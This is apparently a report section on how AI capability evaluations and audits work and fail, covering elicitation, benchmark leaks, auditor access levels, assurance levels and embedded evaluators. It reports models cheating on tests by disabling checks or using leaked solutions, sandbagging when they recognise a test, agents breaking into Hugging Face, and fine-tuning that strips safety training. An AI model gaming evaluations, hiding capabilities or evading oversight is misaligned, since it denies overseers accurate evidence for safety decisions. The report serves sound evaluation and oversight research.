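A better way to argue that a model lacks a capability is what the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify a skill the attack requires, such as solving a particular laboratory problem, and evaluators test the model on that skill many times. Failure at a necessary and fairly easy step is much stronger evidence than failure at the whole attack. The argument depends on the experts being right about what is necessary, and it can also fail if someone combines the model with another that has the missing skill.

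All these calculations assume that the attempts were a fair test of the model. That assumption can fail in several ways, and running more attempts does not correct any of them.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is evaluators' effort to bring out a model's full ability. AISI's methods include rewriting the instructions, adjusting settings, giving the model tools, training it further on similar tasks and getting round its safeguards. Without this work, a low score may show only that the evaluator used the model badly.

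Refusals can make a score understate a model's capability. Suppose that a model refuses 40 of 100 questions about hacking and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 45%, but it got 75% of the questions it attempted right. An attacker who got past the refusals might see accuracy closer to 75%. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that developers keep a version with fewer safety restrictions for testing.

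The number of attempts also affects the score. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the evaluator counts the problem as solved when any of ten attempts works, the expected score is 65%. That figure applies to a user who can check ten answers and keep the best, while 10% is the right figure for someone who needs the first answer to be correct.

Evaluators will overestimate a model's ability if they adjust their instructions until it does well on a set of questions and then report its score on those same questions. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends using a few questions for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

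Setting questions aside for tuning leaves fewer for the final score, which makes it less precise. With a benchmark of 100 questions, the final score might rest on 25. A score of 60% would then have a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 79%, too wide to settle most arguments. The network adds that the proportions are only a rule of thumb, and that a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

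More effort raises an evaluator's confidence, but the evaluator can never be sure of having found the model's limit. AISI said it had a long way to go before it could claim to be near the level that a well-motivated actor might reach. Outsiders also keep finding better techniques after a model is released. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a safety margin or treating results as valid for a limited time, which is sensible, but nobody knows how large the margin should be.

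### The software around the model

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that presents a test to the model, passes on its actions and manages what it can remember. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored Astra at 62.7% on its standard harness. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on another harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory.

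Both scores are valid. The standard harness runs every developer's model the same way, so 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with a rival. The other score is closer to what Astra can do with suitable tools. Assessors of dangerous capabilities should usually give it more weight, because an attacker has no reason to choose the worse software.

The international network similarly advises evaluators to mark outputs the same way every time, but to decide whether to standardise the instructions and settings according to what they want to learn. An auditor can ask for scores both with and without that standardisation. These scores only cover harnesses that somebody has already built, and the gap between Astra's two scores suggests how much a third harness might add.

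### Leaked and faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified is a popular set of 500 programming problems taken from real projects. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

These faults affect at least 82 problems, about 16% of the set. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%. A score well above that could suggest that the model had seen the accepted solutions, which would make it easier to pass the faulty tests. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

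Leaked questions make a model look more capable than it is, which mostly troubles buyers and investors. Faulty questions are worse for safety because they hide capability, and a developer may truthfully report that its model failed a test of something it can do.

Keeping test questions private reduces leaks, but it prevents outsiders from finding faults in them. Private questions may still leak gradually if evaluators send them to a developer's servers for each test. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a compromise proposed by Canada's AI safety institute, in which evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive questions, such as those about weapons. An auditor could then inspect the withheld questions in confidence and search the training data for them.

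### Cheating

Models sometimes get a high score without doing the task. The international network's examples include searching for the answers online, disabling a test that the code fails, and finding a solution file left on the machine. Evaluators then have to decide how to count the result.

How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a capability estimate. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted successes achieved by cheating as failures, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. None of these is clearly right, because a model that cheated might have been unable to solve the task honestly, or might have been able to but found a quicker way.

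Evaluators can prevent some cheating by cutting off internet access and isolating the test machine, though a test without the internet is less realistic. They can also read the record of each attempt, or have another model search thousands of records for suspicious behaviour, but a search is likely to miss a trick nobody has thought of. The network recommends checking a sample of the automatic results against human judgement.

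Cheating is also evidence of capability, because breaking into the program that marks the test may take more skill than passing the test. An auditor who sees only the corrected score would miss this, so the evaluation report should describe what the model did as well as how the evaluator scored it.

### Tests that are too easy

A test can measure a model only if the model fails some of it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval around METR's estimate of 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of the limit of the model's ability.

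Question benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports Astra's results on 37 benchmarks designed to measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. The researchers noted that these high scores made their usual curve fit less well.

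The obvious remedy is to write harder tests. METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). November's update added much longer tasks. But timing people on long tasks takes many hours. If three experts attempted each of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, they would need at least 744 hours in total. Cotra notes that the lengths of METR's long tasks are more often guessed than measured, so the harder test may also be less precise.

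Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should be more rigorous and open when they compare models with humans, and offer a checklist for reporting these comparisons. A model reported to "beat experts" may have been compared with tired volunteers who had no internet access, so an auditor can at least ask who the people were, how long they had and whether they were paid to do well.

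### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario, and behave differently. It might follow rules more carefully than it would elsewhere, or hide a capability by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

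Evaluators can make tests more realistic and search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. If they find any, the international network asks them to report this with the score. But a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so a lack of such remarks doesn't prove that it was unaware of the test.

An unexpectedly low score is another clue that a model may not have done its best. If a model writes excellent software but fails basic hacking exercises, evaluators should investigate, though the cause may be a broken test or a refusal. They can compare related tests, try further training on the task or, if the developer allows it, examine the model's internal activity. None of these methods can yet prove that a model did its best. The problem is serious, but it isn't a reason to discard every result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies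 the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that there was fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks for the sake of very long-term goals.

### Guidance on rigour

Three sets of guidance deal with many of these issues, for different readers. The Frontier Model Forum describes its members' practice. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) is written largely with the EU AI Act in mind and covers benchmarks and human uplift studies. The international network's guidance is for outside evaluators who run automated tests that others designed.

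RAND groups its suggestions under internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluator should be able to show that the result has the claimed cause, holds outside the test and could be obtained again by somebody else. The EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to have the same qualities. The network is more specific about the records needed to reproduce a result, listing full logs, the exact model version, the settings and the version of the test code.

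The Forum asks evaluators to judge how skilled and well-funded the likely attackers are, and to match their elicitation to that. It also warns that a negative result may reflect a poor experiment. However, it leaves developers considerable freedom over how to reach their conclusions, and its report excludes third-party assessments.

The network and the Forum disagree most clearly about preregistration, in which evaluators write down their methods and criteria before they start. The network considers it best practice. The Forum says that it can prevent evaluators from changing the criteria to suit the result, but that it may sometimes be undesirable because evaluators often discover flaws in a new test only while running it. That concern is genuine, but evaluators could register a plan and then report and explain every change. An auditor would find that record useful, particularly if all the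 changes lowered the model's score.

The tests that matter most to a safety case have the least guidance. The network's document omits uplift trials, tests of safeguards and most issues specific to agents, although it refers readers to other guidance on them. The network's members plan further work on agents. Until that work is done, an auditor judging a model's attempt on a cyber range has to assemble the standard from several documents, some written by the companies whose models are being tested.

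## How much access an auditor needs, and how much confidence it buys

An auditor with an ordinary customer account can query a released model but can't check how much compute or which books the developer used to train it. Checking those requires other kinds of access, some of which would expose the developer's most valuable secrets.

### What each kind of access shows

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next token. White-box access covers the model's weights and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it calculates as it processes an input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developer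 built and uses the model.

| Access | Training compute | Training data | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | A hint, if the model is unusually able for its declared compute | Long memorised passages | Successes and failures on tests |
| Output probabilities | A very rough estimate from the model's loss | Membership and dataset inference | More precise scores from fewer queries |
| Weights and activations | Number of parameters | Signs of weights copied from another model | Stronger attacks; possible signs of lying or hidden knowledge |
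| Fine-tuning | Nothing | One form of dataset inference | Abilities that safety training suppressed |
| Versions without safeguards | Nothing | Little | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse |
| Training data | Number of tokens | Sources, harmful material, poisoned text | Whether test questions leaked |
| Logs | Chip-hours, and signs of undeclared runs | Which files the training program read | Results of internal tests; actual misuse |
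| Documents | Model design, invoices, counting rules | Licences and filtering methods | Test plans and unpublished results |
| Staff | Training recorded as experiments | Sources that nobody documented | Tests that the company abandoned |

Most of the evidence about compute and data is outside the model. An auditor with access to all the weights could count the parameters but wouldn't know how many tokens the model was trained on.

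People also use the labels inconsistently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor was able to do.

### The case against relying on outputs

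Outside audits of the leading closed models had mostly used black-box access when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper. Their main objection to such access is that auditors can try only a tiny share of the inputs a model accepts. Suppose a backdoor opens when a prompt contains six particular words, in order, from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10^24 such sequences, and trying them all at a million queries a second would take about 32 billion years.

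With white-box access, an auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail instead of guessing. The auditor can also alter the activations directly, which may expose failures that are very hard to trigger with text. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running gradient searches on open models and trying the results on the closed ones. Auditors and criminals can both use this method without access to the closed model's weights.

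Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If a model refuses to write malware, then writes it well after training on a few dozen examples, it very probably had the ability already. The evidence is weaker if the auditor used thousands of examples, because the model may have learned the skill from them.

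Activations can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' political views. With outputs alone, the auditor can only look for pandering in conversations. With activations, the auditor can train a classifier to detect whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the activations contain no trace of the user's politics, the model has no basis for pandering. However, a poor classifier may miss a trace that is there, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

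Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. It works whatever the model's design, carries less risk than deeper access, and provides evidence about the specific system under audit. They do not settle when an auditor needs more. They also argue that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the developer passes on the system's real answers.

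### Three audits with varied access

In their November 2026 experiments, Goyal and colleagues tested both positions. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's size (their measure of the auditor's compute), its access to the model and the amount of data it received, and scored its answers against ones they already knew.

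| Task | Models audited | Measure | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a bias gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Average error | More queries or a larger probe; access helped little |
| Detect substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | AUC | Access to internal values |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | AUC | One layer of activations, then more data |

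In the bias task, a larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, about as much as more queries did. The second task involved a dishonest developer. For example, when an auditor submits a loan application that the program would refuse, the developer secretly runs a similar one that the program approves, and reports "approve". Goyal and colleagues made the fraud hard to spot by substituting the most similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

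When the probe was given only the yes-or-no answers, it did no better than guessing (an AUC of about 0.50), regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. The layer of activations nearest the output added 0.06 and the layer nearest the input another 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. With all of these, the average AUC was about 0.69, so even an auditor with full access would often have been wrong. But the probe found no signal without access to internal values, and Cen and Alur's guarantee fails when the developer controls the answers.

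For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used existing records in which open models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba judged whether statements were true. In some records the model had been told to answer honestly, and in others to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not these instructions. With the text alone, its AUC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's. Adding one layer of activations raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. When the probe was trained on 3,000 replies, making it 25 times larger raised the AUC by at most 0.035.

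More data could make up for much of the missing access. With 3,000 replies and no activations, the probe scored 0.90, while with 100 replies and one layer of activations it scored 0.92. Using both 3,000 replies and activations gave the best score, 0.98. Goyal and colleagues call such resources "fungible", meaning that an auditor can substitute one for another without changing the quality of the audit. How much of one is needed to replace another depends on the task, and even on the model. Extra replies could fully replace activations for Mistral's model, but no number of queries could replace them in the fraud task. A regulator who can't obtain activations might therefore settle for more queries in a bias audit, but not when the developer may be faking answers.

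More access didn't always help. Probes that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie used to train them averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance, and adding activations lowered the score. The probes had probably learned features of the training examples that had little to do with lying. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar form of deception could have the same problem even with a far better tool.

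These results are a weak guide to audits of frontier models. The probes were small, with at most about 200,000 parameters per block of their network, and at most 30,000 in the lie task, so a better tool might get more from the same access. The charts also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how well the probes perform. Goyal and colleagues knew which replies were lies and could compare every level of access, but a real auditor can do neither.

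None of the three tasks measured a dangerous capability or involved fine-tuning, so the experiments don't test the strongest part of Casper and colleagues' case. Other evidence is mixed. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective that a team with only query access missed, but also a study in which white-box lie detectors did only slightly better than black-box ones. Outputs seem to be enough for some questions and useless for others, so auditors should know which kind they are asking before they negotiate for access.

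### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues say that deep access to a model is of limited use in testing for dangerous capabilities unless evaluators also have information about the model and time to work. They propose three access levels. At AL1, evaluators see the model's outputs and written reasoning, including from versions with fewer safeguards, and get a basic description of the training data and safeguards. AL2 adds output probabilities, fine-tuning and a detailed account of the company's own test methods. AL3 adds activations, gradients, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

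They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers today. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Access to output probabilities can save a lot of time. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 1% of the time. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 1,100 of them to measure that rate with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. With output probabilities, a single query is enough. This works less well for a long cyberattack, which could succeed in many different ways.

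Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious problems. But a longer evaluation may delay the release, and the developer may change the model so much during it that the results no longer apply.

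Charnock and colleagues conclude that the different aspects of access don't seem to substitute for one another. For example, an auditor with the entire dataset may still find it very hard to detect a backdoor from outputs. Their disagreement with Goyal and colleagues is small, since they accept that richer access can partly offset a short deadline, and Goyal and colleagues found some tasks in which nothing could replace access.

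### Why developers refuse

Developers guard a model's weights most closely. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that a developer may restrict access to the weights even among its own staff. Governments also worry about theft, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards.

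More limited access carries risks too. Someone who can see a model's output probabilities can work out parts of its design, such as the width of its internal layers. An evaluator who finds a way past a safety filter has knowledge that criminals would pay for. Logs may contain users' private conversations, and export controls may bar foreign auditors from seeing some material. Supervising an audit also takes staff away from other work.

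Developers also worry that an auditor with several clients will carry ideas from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater danger, because AI companies regularly recruit from their rivals. That is a fair answer to developers who treat auditors as uniquely risky, but each additional person with access still adds some risk.

Evaluators have secrets of their own, above all their private test questions, so a good arrangement has to protect both sides.

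### Ways to protect both sides' secrets

The simplest arrangement is a secured room at the developer's offices, where auditors use the company's machines and take nothing away. Casper and colleagues compare it to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. OpenAI has allowed on-site work, but with narrower access than Casper and colleagues have in mind. It used such a room to show training data to authors' lawyers. In 2026, three outside researchers also spent six days at its offices investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, but they couldn't query the main model involved.

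Auditors can also send their code to the developer. They first write and test it on mock data, which has the same format as the real data but none of its contents. The developer then runs the code on the real data and returns only the results. The research group EleutherAI describes a trial in which an outside evaluator used this method to check a language model's private training data for harmful material. The trial used PySyft, software from the privacy organisation OpenMined. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports an earlier pilot at the video site Dailymotion, where researchers analysed records of which videos people had been shown, without seeing the records themselves.

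Remote execution has two weaknesses. The developer will want to read the auditor's code before running it, because some calculations could let the auditor reconstruct the weights, and reading the code may show the developer what the auditor is looking for. The developer could also run the code on a cleaned-up copy of the data, which the auditor could detect only with fingerprints from the training logs.

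A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip where a program can work on data that even the machine's owner can't read. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the questions, and only the agreed results come out. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot run with staff from AISI and Anthropic on Nvidia H100 chips. The pilot used a set of biology questions and an open-source model that stood in for Anthropic's own.

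OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a more ambitious test with Google. The questions came from private sets held by Singapore's AI safety institute and MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. This is real progress, because both sides had something confidential to protect. However, running a set of questions requires only black-box access to the model, and searching its activations would require much more flexible software. NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

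Zero-knowledge proofs would further reduce the need for trust, because in principle a developer could use them to prove that a particular model produced a particular score without revealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues expect that both enclaves and these proofs will have to handle very large computations more efficiently before evaluators can rely on them at scale. For now, an auditor who needs deep access to a frontier model would probably have to work on site.

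### The developers' narrower view

How much access seems reasonable also depends on what outside assessors are asked to do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions. Assessors can confirm the developer's work by repeating tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. They can test the developer's conclusions with their own methods, including attempts to get past the safeguards. Or they can supply expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of dangerous pathogens.

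These are useful jobs. If a developer reports that a model falls just short of a danger threshold, it makes sense for an outsider to repeat the tests nearest the threshold. Someone reviewing the company's reasoning may also notice that the company has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

The Forum wants outside assessments to complement internal work and to happen "where appropriate". It would give assessors only "the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and weights. An assessor on those terms could find errors in the evidence the developer supplied but would have little chance of finding what the developer left out. The Forum says its report doesn't cover broader auditing or legal compliance, so this limit reflects the report's scope, but it becomes a problem if a company publicly presents such an assessment as an audit.

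### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a limited check from a thorough one. An AAL describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, while Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3 describe only the evaluator's access. An evaluator with full white-box access for two weeks, but no logs or interviews, would still fall well short of AAL-3.

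| Level | Typical access | Duration | Rough cost | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outputs and their scores from several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of the company's statements |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some internal values; compute records; samples of logs and training data; interviews | Months | $1 million or more | That the samples are typical and the company isn't deceiving the auditor |
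| AAL-3, high | Weights, training data, detailed logs, and any system, decision or relevant employee | Several years | Several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records of all relevant computing, short-notice inspections, tests of the chips | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | That nobody has found an unknown way to cheat |

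At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The conclusions cover one system and go out of date quickly. Some recent assessments already reach this level, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as the minimum for frontier AI.

An auditor at AAL-2 relies mainly on direct evidence. The work includes repeating some of the company's own tests, checking that the audited model is the one customers use, and asking staff whether they follow the written rules. The auditor also looks at more of the company, because a favourable finding about one product can mislead. For example, a public chatbot may be well protected while a more capable internal model has fewer restrictions and access to the company's code. Brundage and colleagues set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They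 expected it to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods.

At AAL-3, the auditor can investigate anything and follows major decisions as the company makes them. Automatic monitoring checks for changes to models and unexplained use of compute, and a certificate is no longer valid when something important changes. The auditor can expect to catch most concealment, though perhaps not a sophisticated fraud that tampers with the monitoring.

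At AAL-4, auditors assume the company will cheat whenever it can. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden compute. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and think it might eventually support an agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026, they judged AAL-3 to be very difficult at best and AAL-4 to be infeasible. They thought prompt investment might make AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by the end of that year. That timeline looks optimistic, since AAL-3 relies on proofs of training that researchers have tested mostly on small models. The cost estimates are also loose. A high level does not indicate whether the company is safe, because an auditor could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are poor.

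### The three specimen claims at AAL-1 and AAL-3

The hypothetical developer from the start of this report claimed that its model was "trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP" and "trained only on licensed and public data", and that it "gives no serious help with cyberattacks".

| Claim | A fair conclusion at AAL-1 | A fair conclusion at AAL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The company attests to this figure, and nothing the auditor saw contradicts it | The declared runs add up to about this figure, and unexplained computing is below a stated limit |
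| Data | The auditor found no clear trace of unlicensed text in a limited set of tests | Each source in the inventory has a licence or a public origin, and the inventory matches what the training program read |
| Cyberattacks | Within a few weeks of testing, the auditor found no serious help | Extensive tests, including fine-tuning, found no serious help, and the company had no contrary results |

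The step from AAL-1 to AAL-3 matters most for the compute claim. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take compute figures largely on trust. At AAL-3, they imagine the auditor confirming that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. But this check could miss a breach of the EU threshold, because the claimed total is only 2 × 10^24 FLOP below it. If the agreed size were 10^24 FLOP, three hidden runs of 9 × 10^23 would each go unnoticed and together raise the total to 1.07 × 10^25. The auditor should therefore limit the sum of all unexplained computing, not the size of any one run.

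An AAL-1 auditor could refute the data claim by getting the model to reproduce an unlicensed book, but could hardly confirm the claim. At AAL-3, the auditor could search the data itself and compare it with the training logs. Some errors would remain, because a supplier may have sold text it had no right to sell, and nobody can check the history of billions of documents. An honest report would state how many items the auditor traced to their origin and how many of those had faulty licences.

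The cyberattack claim remains uncertain even at AAL-3. Deep access lets the auditor rule out several explanations for a low score, such as refusals, a weaker test version or unfavourable results the company withheld. But a given number of failed attempts leaves the same uncertainty about the model's true success rate whether the auditor had the weights or an ordinary account.

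## Auditing on the developer's terms

Auditors can say what access they need, but in 2026 developers mostly decided who got access, for how long, and what auditors could publish afterwards. Governments without their own AI industry were in much the same position as private evaluators. In September the leading developers promised outsiders far deeper access, and OpenAI made its first agreements under that promise in November.

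### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes both the terms of the work and its results.

On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged them. OpenAI asked for the last of these. The agreement excluded three questions that someone would need answered to know if the incident could happen again: whether it was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

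OpenAI at first offered the researchers two days on its premises. They worked from about 285 transcripts of an agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time, and gave them a much more complete set on the last visit. They eventually reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in total.

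They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but couldn't search the company's systems themselves. They also couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made unavailable to its own researchers too. That may well have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could test how the model would have acted in slightly different circumstances.

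OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The researchers state at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, but would be much worse off without the statement.

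### Governments that had to ask

The UK's AISI also tests models under voluntary agreements, usually before release. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

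The decision may not always be the developer's. Politico reported later in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep newer models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The Indian Express reported that in October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was now testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the announcement doesn't establish that AISI ever got Mythos 5.1. Narayan warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

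The European Commission had a similar problem in the spring. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had made no such offer for Mythos after four or five meetings. A Commission spokesman wouldn't say whether it had formally asked for access. The Commission also hadn't decided which of its departments or agencies would receive OpenAI's model, or explained how they would keep it secure. A developer could reasonably want answers to those questions before handing over a powerful hacking tool.

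American officials have had more success. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards.

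OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an earlier case in which continued access helped testers find a serious risk. CAISI studied ChatGPT Agent before its release and kept testing it afterwards. Its staff found two previously unknown security flaws, which they at first thought were useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time. If they had been forced to stop after their first results, their findings would have been much more reassuring. But OpenAI describes these agreements as voluntary, so CAISI too depends on companies continuing to cooperate.

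### Promises of employee-like access

The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified, independent outsiders employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. It cites as examples a white paper by GovAI, a research organisation, and a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.

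When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it offered one of the better reasons to give evaluators deep access to a developer's internal systems. METR (2026) wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator can't rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests and would need that deeper access.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators as a first step towards pacing AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same day to follow. Later that month, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is also voluntary, and it commits its signatories to less. Its pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR quotes it, doesn't mention employee-like access.

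OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November and said they supported its commitments under the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describe what each organisation will do. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) focuses on the agreements' limits.

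| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and earlier versions, code, training data and records, monitoring systems, approved staff | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, which may withhold material |
| METR | Dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed; whether OpenAI's systems can recognise it | "Agreed access", with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; scope of the second part still under discussion |
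| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's safety tests after training; in 2027, how the results affect release decisions | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI approves them in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish |

This is much more than an evaluator gets in ordinary pre-release testing, but "employee-like" is a generous description. METR had proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that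 none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a proposed standard that more than 100 people signed, calls for evaluators with full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer. It also calls for developers to embed several organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. OpenAI has chosen four credible organisations with varied expertise, but their assignments are largely separate, so two of them may rarely examine the same evidence and disagree.

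Goodfire fits the Forum's idea of independence least well. Its staff will help debug models and improve their alignment, so they could end up assessing results of their own work. If OpenAI also pays for Goodfire's software, the two have a business relationship beyond the assessment. None of this makes the work less useful to OpenAI, but a reader shouldn't treat it as an audit. (The Forum has ties of its own to the assessors, since its chair, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce.)

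Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. Apollo wants evaluators to test specific safety claims, and under its agreement with OpenAI it will examine four, including the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo can search only the models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to, so finding nothing would support a narrower claim than the one OpenAI wants to make.

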